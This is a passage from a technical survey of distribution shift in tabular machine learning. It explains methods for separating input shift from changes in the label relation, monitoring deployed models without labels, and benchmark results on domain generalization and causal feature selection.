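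Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, say that people usually examine a shift in a table by comparing column means, and warn that this can miss important changes. For example, a hospital that treats many infants and many people in their eighties can have the same average patient age as one that treats mostly middle-aged people. Kulinski and Inouye instead describe how to move the records of one dataset onto the other, either by changing only a few columns or by moving each cluster of records by its own fixed amount. Single values in a sensor signal mean little to a person, so Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2025), in *What is Different Between These Datasets?*, compare typical examples, such as characteristic heart signals. For text, they use a language model to compare attributes that people can understand.

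None of this reveals a Y|X-shift. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, adds a second classifier that predicts the domain from the inputs and the label together. If the label helps to identify the hospital even when the inputs are known, the same inputs must go with different labels at the two hospitals. The measure is

D = CE(Z | X) − CE(Z | X, Y),

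where Z is the domain and CE is the cross-entropy, the average logarithmic loss on held-out records. In theory, D is zero under a pure X-shift of any size. If both domains have the same inputs and each labels them by a fixed rule, D/ln 2 is the share of inputs on which the rules disagree, so a D of 0.069 means 10 percent. In one experiment, Oda swapped two easily confused classes of forest in a region with 22 percent of the data. Measures of the inputs alone stayed at zero, while D rose nine standard deviations above what chance would produce.

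### Splitting the loss of accuracy

A change in P(Y|X) matters to a user only if it makes the model worse. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, measure this with a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). Write P for the source, where the model was trained, and Q for the target. R_P(x) is the model's average error on source records with input x, and R_Q(x) is the same for the target. A difference between R_P(x) and R_Q(x) at the same x can only come from P(Y|X). The comparison is possible only for inputs that occur in both domains, so DISDE makes it on a shared distribution S with density

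s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is high only where both p and q are high. The increase in error from source to target is then the sum of three terms:

- E_S[R_P(X)] − E_P[R_P(X)], an X-shift term. It is large if inputs common to both domains are harder for the model than typical source inputs. Giving such records more weight in training may help.
- E_S[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)], the Y|X-shift term. It may call for new columns or for labelled data from the target.
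- E_Q[R_Q(X)] − E_S[R_Q(X)], another X-shift term. It is large if the model does badly on inputs that are frequent in the target but rare in the source. The remedy is to collect more records of that type.

A small example needs only one binary input, which equals 1 for patients who have already been in hospital in the past year.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with input 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
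| Error at input 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Error at input 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Total error | 0.12 | 0.30 |

For input 0, p·q/(p + q) is 0.8 · 0.2/1 = 0.16, and for input 1 it is 0.2 · 0.8/1 = 0.16. The shared distribution is therefore half and half. On it, the average error is 0.15 with the source's error rates and 0.225 with the target's. The three terms are

0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03

0.225 − 0.15 = 0.075

0.30 − 0.225 = 0.075,

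which add up to the total increase of 0.18. The Y|X-shift accounts for 0.075/0.18, or 42 percent.

That percentage depends on which inputs are used for the comparison. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simpler two-term decomposition that compares the error rates on the target's inputs. There the Y|X-shift adds 0.8 · 0.15 = 0.12, or 67 percent of the loss. On the source's inputs it would add 0.2 · 0.15 = 0.03, or 17 percent. All three figures are correct, so anyone who describes a shift as "mostly Y|X" should specify which inputs the comparison used. Cai and colleagues report that in practice their conclusions changed little between several definitions of the shared distribution, but all of those definitions favour inputs common to both domains.

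With many columns, nobody can tabulate the errors for every input, so DISDE reuses the classifier that distinguishes the domains. If the two samples are the same size, each source record gets a weight equal to the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and each target record gets the probability that it came from the source. In the example, source records with input 1 get weight 0.8 and the others get 0.2. Since 20 percent of source records have input 1, both groups have a total weight of 0.16. The weighted averages of the model's errors then estimate its error on the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues give a correction to the weights for samples of different sizes.

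The method was tested on US census data, with shifts created for the test. The task was to predict whether a person has a job. The table gives each term in percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Source and target | Common but harder inputs | Changed relation of label to input | Inputs rare in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, without education | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| People up to age 25 to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
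| Mostly people up to age 25 to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

In each case, a remedy based on the diagnosis worked. Adding an education column raised accuracy in Maryland from 61 to 70 percent. Training on people of all ages instead of only young people raised accuracy from 66 to 73 percent. Where older people were underrepresented but not absent, reweighting the existing records was enough to raise accuracy from 69 to 80 percent. Choosing a remedy is harder for a user who doesn't know the cause in advance, because a large Y|X term doesn't show which column is missing.

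### Finding the records where the relation changed

An average Y|X term also doesn't say which records it comes from. Liu and colleagues extended DISDE to search for a region of inputs where P(Y|X) differs most:

1. Train a classifier to tell source from target, and use it to weight the records towards the shared distribution.
2. Train one model of the label on the weighted source records and another on the weighted target records.
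3. Compute the difference between the two models' predictions for every record.
4. Fit a shallow decision tree that predicts the size of this difference from the columns, and report the branches where it exceeds a chosen threshold.

The weighting is necessary because two models can also disagree about an input that one of them has rarely seen. The shallow tree gives a readable description. When the income task was moved from California to Puerto Rico, the tree picked out college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education.

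Liu and colleagues tried two uses of this finding. They added 250 labelled records from Puerto Rico to the training data, and found that records from the identified region improved accuracy more than records drawn at random. They also reasoned that jobs in these fields depend on communication and that most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so they added a column for proficiency in English. With this column, the loss of accuracy for one model, XGBoost, fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but there was no significant improvement in South Dakota. The algorithm identified the group of people, but Liu and colleagues had to supply the explanation themselves, and they present the case as an illustration, not a rigorous test.

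Singh and colleagues turned the search into a statistical test called SHIFT. The user sets the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss of accuracy that matter, and the test looks for a subgroup above both limits. If it finds one, it tests whether a shift in a few columns can explain the loss. Singh and colleagues moved a model of health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana and retrained it only for the affected subgroup and only with demographic columns. This raised AUROC from 0.692 to 0.748. Retraining on everything raised it to 0.730, but the confidence intervals of the two updates overlap.

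### How much a model trained on the target would gain

A model can lose accuracy because it learned the wrong rule for the target or because the outcome there is harder to predict. Liu and colleagues separate these with relative regret,

E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_P(X))] / min_f E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))] − 1,

where ℓ is the loss, f_P is the model trained on the source, and the minimum is the loss of the best model of the same type for the target. If the source model is wrong on 30 percent of target records and a model trained on the target is wrong on 20 percent, the relative regret is 0.5. If both are wrong on 30 percent, it is zero.

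The example with one binary input shows why this measure is needed alongside DISDE. Suppose the model predicts "no readmission" for everyone, so it is wrong about every patient who returns. Among patients with input 1, 20 percent return in the source and 35 percent in the target. Since 35 percent is still less than half, "no readmission" remains the most accurate prediction. The relative regret is therefore zero, even though 42 percent of the loss comes from a Y|X-shift. Improving accuracy would require a new column, because retraining on the target would not help.

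This changes if the hospital uses the predicted risk instead of a yes-or-no prediction. A source model would give these patients a risk of 20 percent when the true risk is 35 percent. Its average squared error in the target would be 0.218, compared with 0.200 for a model that predicts the true risks, so the relative regret is 9 percent. For readmission, where most patients don't return, a loss based on the predicted risk is therefore more informative than accuracy.

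Liu and colleagues found small relative regret in five common tabular tests that train on the largest demographic group and evaluate on the smallest, such as training on white men and evaluating on non-white women. This suggests that the outcome depends on the inputs in much the same way in both groups, and that such tests provide little information about Y|X-shifts. Measuring relative regret requires enough labelled target data to train a good model. With too few records, the target model will be poor and the regret will look smaller than it is.

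### Overlap, sample size and the choice of columns

All of these methods depend on overlap between the source and target inputs. Suppose only 1 percent of source patients but 99 percent of target patients have input 1. The shared distribution is again half and half, so half of the estimate with the source's error rates depends on 1 percent of the source records, or 20 patients out of 2,000. If those patients have an error rate of 20 percent, the standard error of that rate is about 9 points, which adds about 4.5 points of uncertainty to the average. If the domains have no inputs in common, the decomposition isn't valid.

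Oda's measure has a similar limit. D plus the information that the inputs give about the domain can be at most ln 2. When the inputs alone identify the hospital almost perfectly, D must therefore be close to zero, whether or not P(Y|X) has changed. A poor domain classifier can also make D suggest a change in P(Y|X) when there is none. In an example that Oda constructed with a pure X-shift, the true D was zero, but logistic regression could not represent the shift and gave 0.024, while gradient boosting gave −0.003.

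Estimation error matters most when the loss of accuracy is small. In the census examples, the Y|X terms had standard errors of about 0.4 to 1.3 points across cases and methods. Errors of that size still allow a clear conclusion when the loss is eight points, but the percentage would mean little if the loss were two points. Liu and colleagues included only pairs of domains with losses above eight points when they counted how often Y|X-shifts dominate in real tables. Cai and colleagues recommend estimating the error with the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation on resampled records. The terms can also be negative, for example if the model does better on the target's typical inputs, and then the percentages can exceed 100.

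Whether a shift counts as an X-shift or a Y|X-shift also depends on which columns the data contain, as with the unrecorded job security of the loan applicants. People in Maryland tend to be more educated than people in West Virginia, so adding education to the table turns part of the Y|X-shift between the two states into an X-shift.

The same dependence applies to features that a network learns. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training (ERM) with DANN on satellite images from later years, using each network's features in place of X. ERM lost 7.4 points, nearly all through shifts in the features. DANN, which makes the features of the two domains look alike, reduced those shifts but created a change in the relation between features and labels, which accounted for 5.3 of the 7.0 points it lost.

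### Missing columns, new definitions and the effects of decisions

DISDE assumes that both domains have the same columns and that each column means the same thing in both. If the sixth hospital doesn't record smoking, someone might fill the column with the average from the other five. A domain classifier would then separate the domains by that constant value, making them appear not to overlap.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *TabFSBench*, measured how models perform when columns are missing, which they call feature shift. They used 12 tables and removed columns only from the test data, replacing numbers with the training average and categories with the most common value. The table gives results for five of the 24 models on yes-or-no tasks, with columns removed at random. Losses are percentages of the original accuracy.

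| Model | Rank with all columns | 20% removed | 40% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernNCA | 1 | −16.1 | −27.1 | −32.9 |
| CatBoost | 2 | −3.5 | −10.5 | −23.8 |
| XGBoost | 3 | −7.6 | −21.8 | −32.8 |
| TabLLM | 9 | −2.2 | −4.2 | −6.6 |
| NODE | 22 | −0.9 | −3.1 | −10.9 |

ModernNCA, the most accurate model with all columns present, fell to 22nd place when a fifth of them were missing, while CatBoost rose to first. NODE lost little accuracy, but its accuracy was low to begin with. Across the 12 tables, models that were more accurate with all columns still tended to be more accurate with some missing, so ModernNCA is an exception. Models lost more accuracy when the missing columns were more strongly correlated with the label, and the correlation between the loss and the sum of those columns' correlations was 0.74.

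Cheng and colleagues also found that models trained without the missing columns did better than models that were given filled-in values for them. The hospital group can therefore avoid much of this problem by asking the sixth hospital which columns it records and training only on those. *TabFSBench* doesn't cover columns that are present but recorded differently, which are harder to notice.

Singh and colleagues found such a column when they moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percent overall and by 15.4 percent in a subgroup with 42 percent of the patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as the leading explanation for both the X-shift and the Y|X-shift. Singh and colleagues note that this combination can mean that a column's definition has changed, and the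 two hospitals had extracted the number differently. After they corrected this difference, the test no longer found a subgroup with a significant loss from X-shift. A method that searched for stable features might have learned to ignore the column, losing useful information because of a data error.

Changed label definitions appear as Y|X-shifts. If one hospital counts a planned return for chemotherapy as a readmission and another doesn't, identical patients get different labels. The decomposition can't distinguish this from a real difference in risk. Applying both definitions to the same hundred patients shows whether the definitions produce different labels, and recomputing the labels using one definition removes the discrepancy.

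Replacing a device can shift both the inputs and their relation to the label. Suppose a new laboratory machine reads 0.5 units higher than the old one. Every recorded value moves up, and a reading of 7.0 now indicates the same risk that 6.5 used to, even though the patients haven't changed. Measuring some blood samples on both machines would show how much to correct the readings.

Decisions based on a model can alter the data later used to check it. Suppose nurses call every patient whose predicted risk is 40 percent, and the calls reduce the risk to 20 percent. The model now appears to overestimate the risk, and DISDE would report a Y|X-shift. If the model were retrained on the new records without a column for the calls, it would predict a risk of 20 percent for these patients. The nurses would then stop calling them, and the risk would return to 40 percent. Recording the calls helps to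 explain the change, but if every such patient gets one, the new records can't show what the risk would be without it. Estimating that risk would require records from before the calls began or from a hospital that doesn't make them.

### What monitoring can detect without labels

After a model goes into use, inputs arrive immediately but outcomes come later, if at all. Monitoring the inputs can detect an X-shift but not a pure Y|X-shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains that if P(X) hasn't changed, any statistic computed from X has the same distribution as before, even if P(Y|X) has changed. This includes the model's predictions and confidence, which depend only on X. In the paper's experiments, a pure Y|X-shift did not change any of these measures.

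Monitoring can still try to distinguish harmful X-shifts from harmless ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, a method for TabPFN and TabICL, two models pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. CALD briefly adjusts the last part of the model to stay correct on a set of old, labelled records while changing its original predictions on a new batch. These goals conflict if the new records resemble the old ones, and the loss on the old records stays high. If the new records are very different, the model can meet both goals, so an unusually low loss on the old records triggers an alarm.

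The tests covered 14 datasets, seven of which had a harmful shift, meaning that accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. On six of these seven, CALD with the better of the two models (TabICL and TabPFN) detected at least 99 percent of the shifted batches. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, the detection rate was 100 percent with TabICL but 19 percent with TabPFN. CALD had more difficulty with harmless shifts. On diabetic patient readmission data, it raised an alarm for at least 92 percent of batches, although accuracy had risen by 2.3 points. MMD, which compares the input distributions directly, did worse, raising an alarm for nearly every batch in five of the seven harmless cases.

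Nguyen and colleagues prove that no monitor of this type can raise alarms exactly when a shift is harmful, because accuracy depends on whether the new records fall where the model makes mistakes. They do not intend CALD to detect Y|X-shift or pure label shift. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) gives guarantees for a related method, also under assumptions about how the distribution changes. For tables, where Y|X-shifts are common, the absence of an alarm from any of these monitors is weak evidence that a model still works.

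A small labelled sample is more reliable. At an error rate of 12 percent, about 1,000 labelled records give a standard error of one percentage point, and 100 are enough to detect a rise to 30 percent. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few true labels with artificial labels for many other records, and limits the rate of false alarms without assuming anything about the shift. The hospital group will have true labels for its first patients at the sixth hospital a month after they go home. The American retailer won't know which customers have left for a year, and a promotion could begin and end in that time.

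## How domain generalization methods do on tabular data

The hospital group can measure what kind of shift it faces, but it still has to choose a method. Results on other tabular datasets are better evidence for that choice than results on photographs. Since 2023, several studies have tested the methods from DomainBed, or similar ones, on patient records, survey answers and measurements from ships.

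### TableShift

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compares 19 methods on 15 tasks with yes-or-no outcomes. Ten of the tasks have several training domains, which methods such as IRM and CORAL need. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost in the new domain for nine tasks. The figures are for XGBoost or LightGBM, whichever had the higher validation accuracy. Both are boosted tree models, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it.

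| Outcome | What separates the domains | Several training domains | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student answers the next question correctly | School | Yes | 34.49 |
| Borrower repays a home equity loan | Estimated risk level | No | 22.58 |
| Person has public health insurance | Disability | No | 14.46 |
| College has a low completion rate | Type of institution | Yes | 11.16 |
| Intensive care patient dies in hospital | Type of insurance | Yes | 6.30 |
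| Diabetic patient returns within 30 days | Source of admission | Yes | 5.94 |
| Person has diabetes | Race | Yes | 4.48 |
| Person voted for president | Region | Yes | 2.58 |
| Worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | Yes | 1.25 |

These losses don't show how common harmful shifts are, because Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which well-tuned models lost accuracy.

The 19 methods included three kinds of boosted trees, six neural networks, five methods from DomainBed (IRM, CORAL, MMD, DANN and mixup) and several forms of distributionally robust optimization. Each method had 100 tuning trials per task, compared with 20 in DomainBed. The researchers chose models by training-domain validation.

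No method consistently beat the boosted trees on new domains. Some of the specialized methods had a smaller performance gap between training domains and new domains, but mainly because they did worse in the training domains.

A model can achieve a small gap between its accuracy in known domains and in a new one by always predicting the most common outcome. Suppose 15 percent of patients are readmitted at five known hospitals and 20 percent at a new one. A model that predicts "no readmission" for everyone is 85 percent accurate at the known hospitals and 80 percent accurate at the new one, a gap of five points. A model with accuracies of 88 and 82 percent has a six-point gap but is more accurate at both the known hospitals and the new one. Accuracy in the new domain is therefore a better basis for comparing methods than the gap.

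### Separating the objective from the model

TableShift's ranking compares training objectives and model types at the same time. Researchers designed most domain generalization objectives for neural networks, and Gardner and colleagues ran them on neural networks, while the strongest baselines were tree-based models. If IRM scores below XGBoost, the cause may be the network rather than IRM's objective. The fair baseline for IRM is the same kind of network with ordinary training.

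*When Shifts Happen*, by Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, gives figures for both baselines. The table shows percent accuracy for models that use all available columns. V-REx penalizes differences in error between the training domains.

| Method | Training domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 85.2 | 77.0 |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 83.6 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 72.3 |
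| IRM | 71.2 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 59.7 | 63.1 |

On new domains, IRM scored 12.1 points below XGBoost. The ordinary network scored 3.7 points below XGBoost, so about a third of IRM's deficit comes from the type of model and the rest from the objective. V-REx did better on new domains than on its training domains but still came last. The low scores of IRM and V-REx on their training domains suggest that they failed to learn these tasks properly, perhaps because their penalties were too strong, so these results are weak evidence of how a well-fitted invariant model would do.

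*Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023), a study of regression, avoids the confound by giving every method the same network. It follows DomainBed's tuning procedure on three large datasets. Two cover a cargo ship's power use, one with simulated data and one with real measurements. Their test data come from later dates and different wind speeds. The third covers air temperature, and its test data come from later dates and different climates. The table gives mean absolute error, so lower is better.

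| Method | Ship, simulated (kW) | Ship, real (kW) | Temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, in-distribution | 875 | 996 | 1.353 |
| ERM | 932 | 1,576 | 1.741 |
| CORAL | 916 | 1,679 | 1.741 |
| MMD | 917 | 1,579 | 1.737 |
| Group DRO | 934 | 1,784 | 1.734 |
| IRM | 934 | 1,782 | 1.737 |
| IB-IRM (IRM with compressed features) | 1,136 | 1,531 | 1.759 |

Except in the first row, all errors are for shifted conditions. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found for images, a method that gains on one dataset loses on another. IB-IRM has the lowest error on the real ship data, 45 kilowatts below ERM, but ERM's result has an uncertainty of 133 kilowatts. On the simulated data, IB-IRM's error is 22 percent higher than ERM's. Kolesnikov notes that tabular data lacks the advanced augmentation and pretrained models that help on images, so neither can explain this near-tie.

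Wild-Tab also shows that error on a held-out domain can be a poor guide to error on a new one. Kolesnikov chose models by their error on validation data from shifted conditions. On the real ship data, all ten methods had validation errors between 610 and 673 kilowatts, but test errors between 1,531 and 1,784. The method with the lowest validation error did not have the lowest test error. A hospital group that chooses a model by leaving out one known hospital faces the same risk if a new hospital differs in ways the left-out one did not.

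### WhyShift

Liu and colleagues built the WhyShift benchmark from the census data behind their Puerto Rico example and from records of taxi rides and road accidents. They tested 22 methods on its five datasets, in more than 86,000 configurations. Most models were trained on data from one state or city and tested on another, so the study left out methods such as IRM and CORAL, which need several training domains. It included distributionally robust optimization, methods that reweight or resample small groups, and fairness methods that limit differences in predictions or errors between groups such as men and women.

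The table covers the seven settings that the paper presents in detail. The loss is given in percentage points for the best XGBoost model. Liu and colleagues divided this loss using DISDE, the decomposition by Cai and colleagues. R² measures how well a straight line predicts a model's accuracy in the new domain from its accuracy in the old one, across 22 methods with 200 configurations each.

| Task and shift | Loss | Share due to Y\|X-shift | R² |
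|---|---|---|---|
| Severe accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moved house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Long taxi ride, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public insurance, New York 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

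For the accident data, accuracy in California barely predicts accuracy in Oregon. The line fits best for the age shift, which Liu and colleagues created artificially to have an X-shift without a Y|X-shift. They conclude that accuracy on the line fails under strong Y|X-shift. The contrast between the top five rows and the bottom two supports this, but the share of Y|X-shift doesn't determine the fit by itself, because the taxi data have the largest share and the best fit of the top five.

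Y|X-shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87.2 percent of the 169 pairs of domains where the loss exceeded eight points. The exact share is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives 80 percent and also uses 169 as the number of all pairs in the seven settings. By either figure, Y|X-shift was the main cause of most large losses in these data.

Tree ensembles did well on the new domain in six of the seven settings because they were already more accurate on the original domain. They lost about as much accuracy as other methods when the domain changed. The fairness and reweighting methods used XGBoost as their underlying model, so the type of model cannot explain why they showed no clear improvement over plain XGBoost. This makes it less likely that TableShift's result only reflects a difference between trees and networks.

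Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) had the most variable results. It trains a model f to do well on the worst distribution Q within a distance ρ of the training distribution P:

min over f of max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))].

The set of distributions Q is the ambiguity set, and ρ is its radius. In the loan example, identical applicants default with probability 8.5 percent in one region and 22.5 percent in another. Suppose the ambiguity set allows each record's weight to double at most. If the mix of applicants stays the same, the highest default risk in the set is 17 percent. A radius large enough to include the second region would also include many distributions that will never occur, and the model would have to guard against all of them.

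The revised 2025 study by Wang and colleagues looks at DRO more closely, covering 45 methods, eight datasets and 172 pairs of domains. Robust methods again did no better than ordinary ones. The type of underlying model (such as LightGBM) and the choice of hyperparameters affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius did.

Labelled records from the new domain helped more reliably. In the earlier test, Liu and colleagues trained five ordinary methods, from logistic regression to XGBoost, on 20,000 Californian records, and 250 well-chosen records from Puerto Rico improved the resulting models. Labels from the new domain also helped in choosing hyperparameters. Three selection rules that used only Californian data gave similar results, while selecting on data from Puerto Rico substantially improved both DRO and the tree ensembles.

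An accuracy near 80 percent measured on 250 labels has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. So the hospital group could use its first 250 patients at the sixth hospital to reject a configuration that does badly there, but not to rank configurations whose accuracies differ by only one point.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree about the line

In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy in the training domains and accuracy in new ones, and concluded that improving the first is likely to improve the second. That corresponds to an R² of 0.66, well above most of WhyShift's values. But TableShift's correlation comes from one plot of all 15 tasks, while WhyShift fits a separate line to each setting.

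Pooling results from several tasks can make accuracy in the training domains and accuracy in a new domain look positively correlated, even when they aren't within any single task. Suppose three models score 95, 96 and 97 percent in the training domains of an easy task, and 94, 93 and 92 percent in its new domain. On a harder task, they score 75, 76 and 77 percent in the training domains and 72, 71 and 70 percent in the new one. Within each task the correlation is −1, so choosing the model with the best validation score in the training domains would pick the one that does worst in the new domain. Across all six points the correlation is 0.99, because both accuracies are higher on the easy task.

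Good models reach about 97 percent accuracy on TableShift's unemployment task and about 80 percent on its income task. Because accuracy differs this much between tasks, the correlation pooled across them is little help in choosing a model for one table.

Gardner and colleagues also averaged each method's accuracy over the same ten tasks, which removes the effect of differences in task difficulty. Ordinary methods with higher average accuracy in the training domains still had higher average accuracy in new ones. The robust methods followed a parallel trend, but with lower accuracy in the training domains for a given accuracy in new ones. The averages could hide a few tasks in which the trend is downward, but they suggest that better ordinary models usually stayed better after the shift.

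Nastl and Hardt's *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* reused 14 of the tasks. In each task, models with more columns did at least as well as models with fewer, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new domain. Because the study compared sets of columns, it doesn't show that the same holds between training methods.

The robust methods' separate line may be useful, because it means that for the same accuracy in the training domains, they do better in new domains than ordinary methods would. If their objectives could be combined with a stronger model without losing this advantage, the combination would beat both the current robust methods and the stronger model alone. Gardner and colleagues made a first attempt with more advanced networks and saw no qualitative change, though they say such combinations need more extensive testing.

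In TableShift, the drop in accuracy from the training domains to new domains correlated with the change in label proportions (0.71). Together with accuracy in the training domains, this change explained 99 percent of the variance in accuracy on new domains. The change has only one value per task, so it explains why accuracy drops more on some tasks than others but can't help choose between methods on the same task. Methods designed for label shift didn't eliminate the drop, and they often lowered accuracy in both the training domains and the new ones.

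TableShift's link to label shift is compatible with WhyShift's finding of Y|X-shift, at least where an unrecorded variable causes both shifts. For example, if more loan applicants have insecure jobs and the data doesn't record job security, comparing label proportions shows a label shift and DISDE shows a Y|X-shift.

In an exploratory finding, Gardner and colleagues also suggest that the unexplained losses may come mainly from X-shift. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.99 between the change in a model's predictions and the change in the inputs. But a model's predictions depend only on the inputs, so the correlation would be high whether or not P(Y|X) had also changed.

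Finally, the studies use different shifts. In TableShift's income task, models train on several regions and lose 1.25 points in the new one. In WhyShift's income task, they train only on California and lose 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, which Liu and colleagues selected to represent a strong Y|X-shift. The hospital group has five training hospitals, so its situation is closer to TableShift's, unless its sixth hospital is as unusual as Puerto Rico.

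### Causal columns or all columns

Another approach is to keep the training method unchanged and use only the columns that cause the outcome. The argument for this requires that the table contain every direct cause of the outcome, and that these causes produce the outcome in the same way in the new domain, whatever else changes. Then P(Y | causes) is the same in both domains, and a model of it has the smallest possible worst-case error over all such changes.

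Nastl and Hardt tested this idea on 16 tasks. They used medical and social research to sort each table's columns by their causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, they classified education and former smoking as causal. They called obesity and exercise "arguably causal" because a diagnosis also changes how people live. They classified high blood pressure as anti-causal, meaning that it results from diabetes rather than causing it. They trained about 42,000 models on the different sets of columns.

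In all 16 tasks, the models using all columns had the best accuracy in both the training domains and the new domain, up to error bars. Models using the arguably causal columns came second, and those using only the strictly causal columns came last. The models with only causal columns also lost at least as much accuracy between domains as the models with all columns, except on one task where they lost less because they predicted the majority label.

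The strictly causal sets are a weak test because they leave out too many columns. They contain 5 of 46 columns for readmission and 5 of 7,491 for deaths in intensive care. In seven tasks, models trained on these sets did little more than predict the majority label. The arguably causal sets are more informative, with 42 of the 46 columns for readmission. In 15 of the 16 tasks, their drop in performance between domains was indistinguishable from the drop with all columns.

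On the eight tasks with enough training domains, Nastl and Hardt also ran IRM, V-REx and three related methods, which look for causal relations automatically. None did better than ordinary training on the arguably causal columns. They also tested 500 random sets of columns for each task. Only a few sets significantly beat the full set, all on the task of predicting students' answers. On that task, leaving out the skill that a question tests improved accuracy at new schools, even though the skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly.

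*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, a reply to Nastl and Hardt, argues that this was not a proper test of the theory. It points out that the non-causal columns were stable and shows that many of the "causal" ones were not. In the income data, for example, the relation of place of birth and race to income changed a lot between regions. A cause acting through a stable mechanism should not behave like this, so either Nastl and Hardt misclassified these columns or unrecorded variables affected the relation. Some of the instability may come from how TableShift defines the domains. The insurance task separates people with and without disabilities, and two of the unstable columns record difficulty seeing and difficulty thinking or remembering.

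The reply also gives a simulated case in which causal columns win. The outcome is

y = a·x + s·(bᵀr) + noise,

where x is the causal column, r holds the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. With s = 1 in the test data too, the model with all columns had the lower error, and with s = −1 the causal model did.

If x and r are independent, the noise has variance 1, and bᵀr has mean 0 and variance v, then a model fitted to plenty of data with all columns has an expected squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²v, and the causal model has 1 + s²v. The causal model is therefore better only if s is below ½, which means the non-causal columns must lose more than half of their effect before dropping them reduces the error. This fits the earlier example, where colour had to become less reliable than shape. Nastl and Hardt also found in their own simulations that causal columns do better only under a strong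 shift.

A column can be stable across domains without being a cause of the outcome. In an example from *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), a model that uses the causes of an outcome is wrong 20 percent of the time in every domain. A model that also uses an unstable column is wrong 1 and 4 percent of the time in the two training domains and 49 percent in the new one. A third model uses only an effect of the outcome and has a small error in all three domains, because the outcome produces this effect in the same way everywhere. A blood test that reacts to a disease could be such a column.

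Abbavaram and colleagues suggest why extra columns helped in real tables. They assume that a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the outcome, and that its distribution changes between domains. A column that causes nothing can still contain information about the hidden variable, and they prove that adding such a column reduces the remaining concept shift (Y|X-shift).

In the loan example, the default risk was 40 percent for applicants with insecure jobs and 5 percent for those with secure ones. Ten percent of applicants in the first region had insecure jobs, compared with 50 percent in the second. Suppose the table also records whether an applicant is paid weekly, which is true of 95 percent of those with insecure jobs and 5 percent of those with secure ones.

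| | Risk in first region | Risk in second region |
|---|---|---|
| Without the wage column | 8.5% | 22.5% |
| Weekly wages | 28.8% | 38.3% |
| No weekly wages | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Without the wage column, a model trained on the first region underestimates default risk in the second by 14 points. With the column, it underestimates the risk by about 5.5 points on average, 9.5 for the half of applicants with weekly wages and 1.6 for the others. Weekly wages don't cause defaults, so a researcher who kept only causal columns would discard the best available proxy for job security.

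The two sides disagree less about practice than about theory. Nastl and Hardt say their results don't contradict causal theory, but its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such tables. The reply agrees that a table rarely contains every cause. Neither gives the hospital group a reason to drop a column just because it doesn't cause readmission. The group would have a better reason if it specifically expected the column's meaning to change, for example because of a new billing system at the sixth hospital.

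### Additive models and missing regions of the data

Most of these studies changed the training objective or the columns. The form of the model may also matter, at least for X-shifts. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) tests an additive model, which predicts the outcome as a sum of smooth curves for single columns and smooth surfaces for pairs of columns:

f(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Boosted trees predict a constant value within each small region, so where the training data have a gap, they tend to repeat a value from its edge. A smooth curve can interpolate across the gap. If risk rises steadily with age and the training data contain nobody between 60 and 70, the curve gives a 65-year-old a risk between that of a 60-year-old and that of a 70-year-old.

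To test this, the researchers cut regions out of the middle of ordinary regression datasets and used them as test data. A search procedure moved each region until a simple model, such as nearest neighbours, predicted it badly. They then compared how much R² fell for their additive model and for LightGBM on 22 datasets. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average outcome.

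The additive model lost less than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets. Its average advantage was 0.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.49. Two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury rates, accounted for more than half of the total advantage, and the median advantage was only 0.12.

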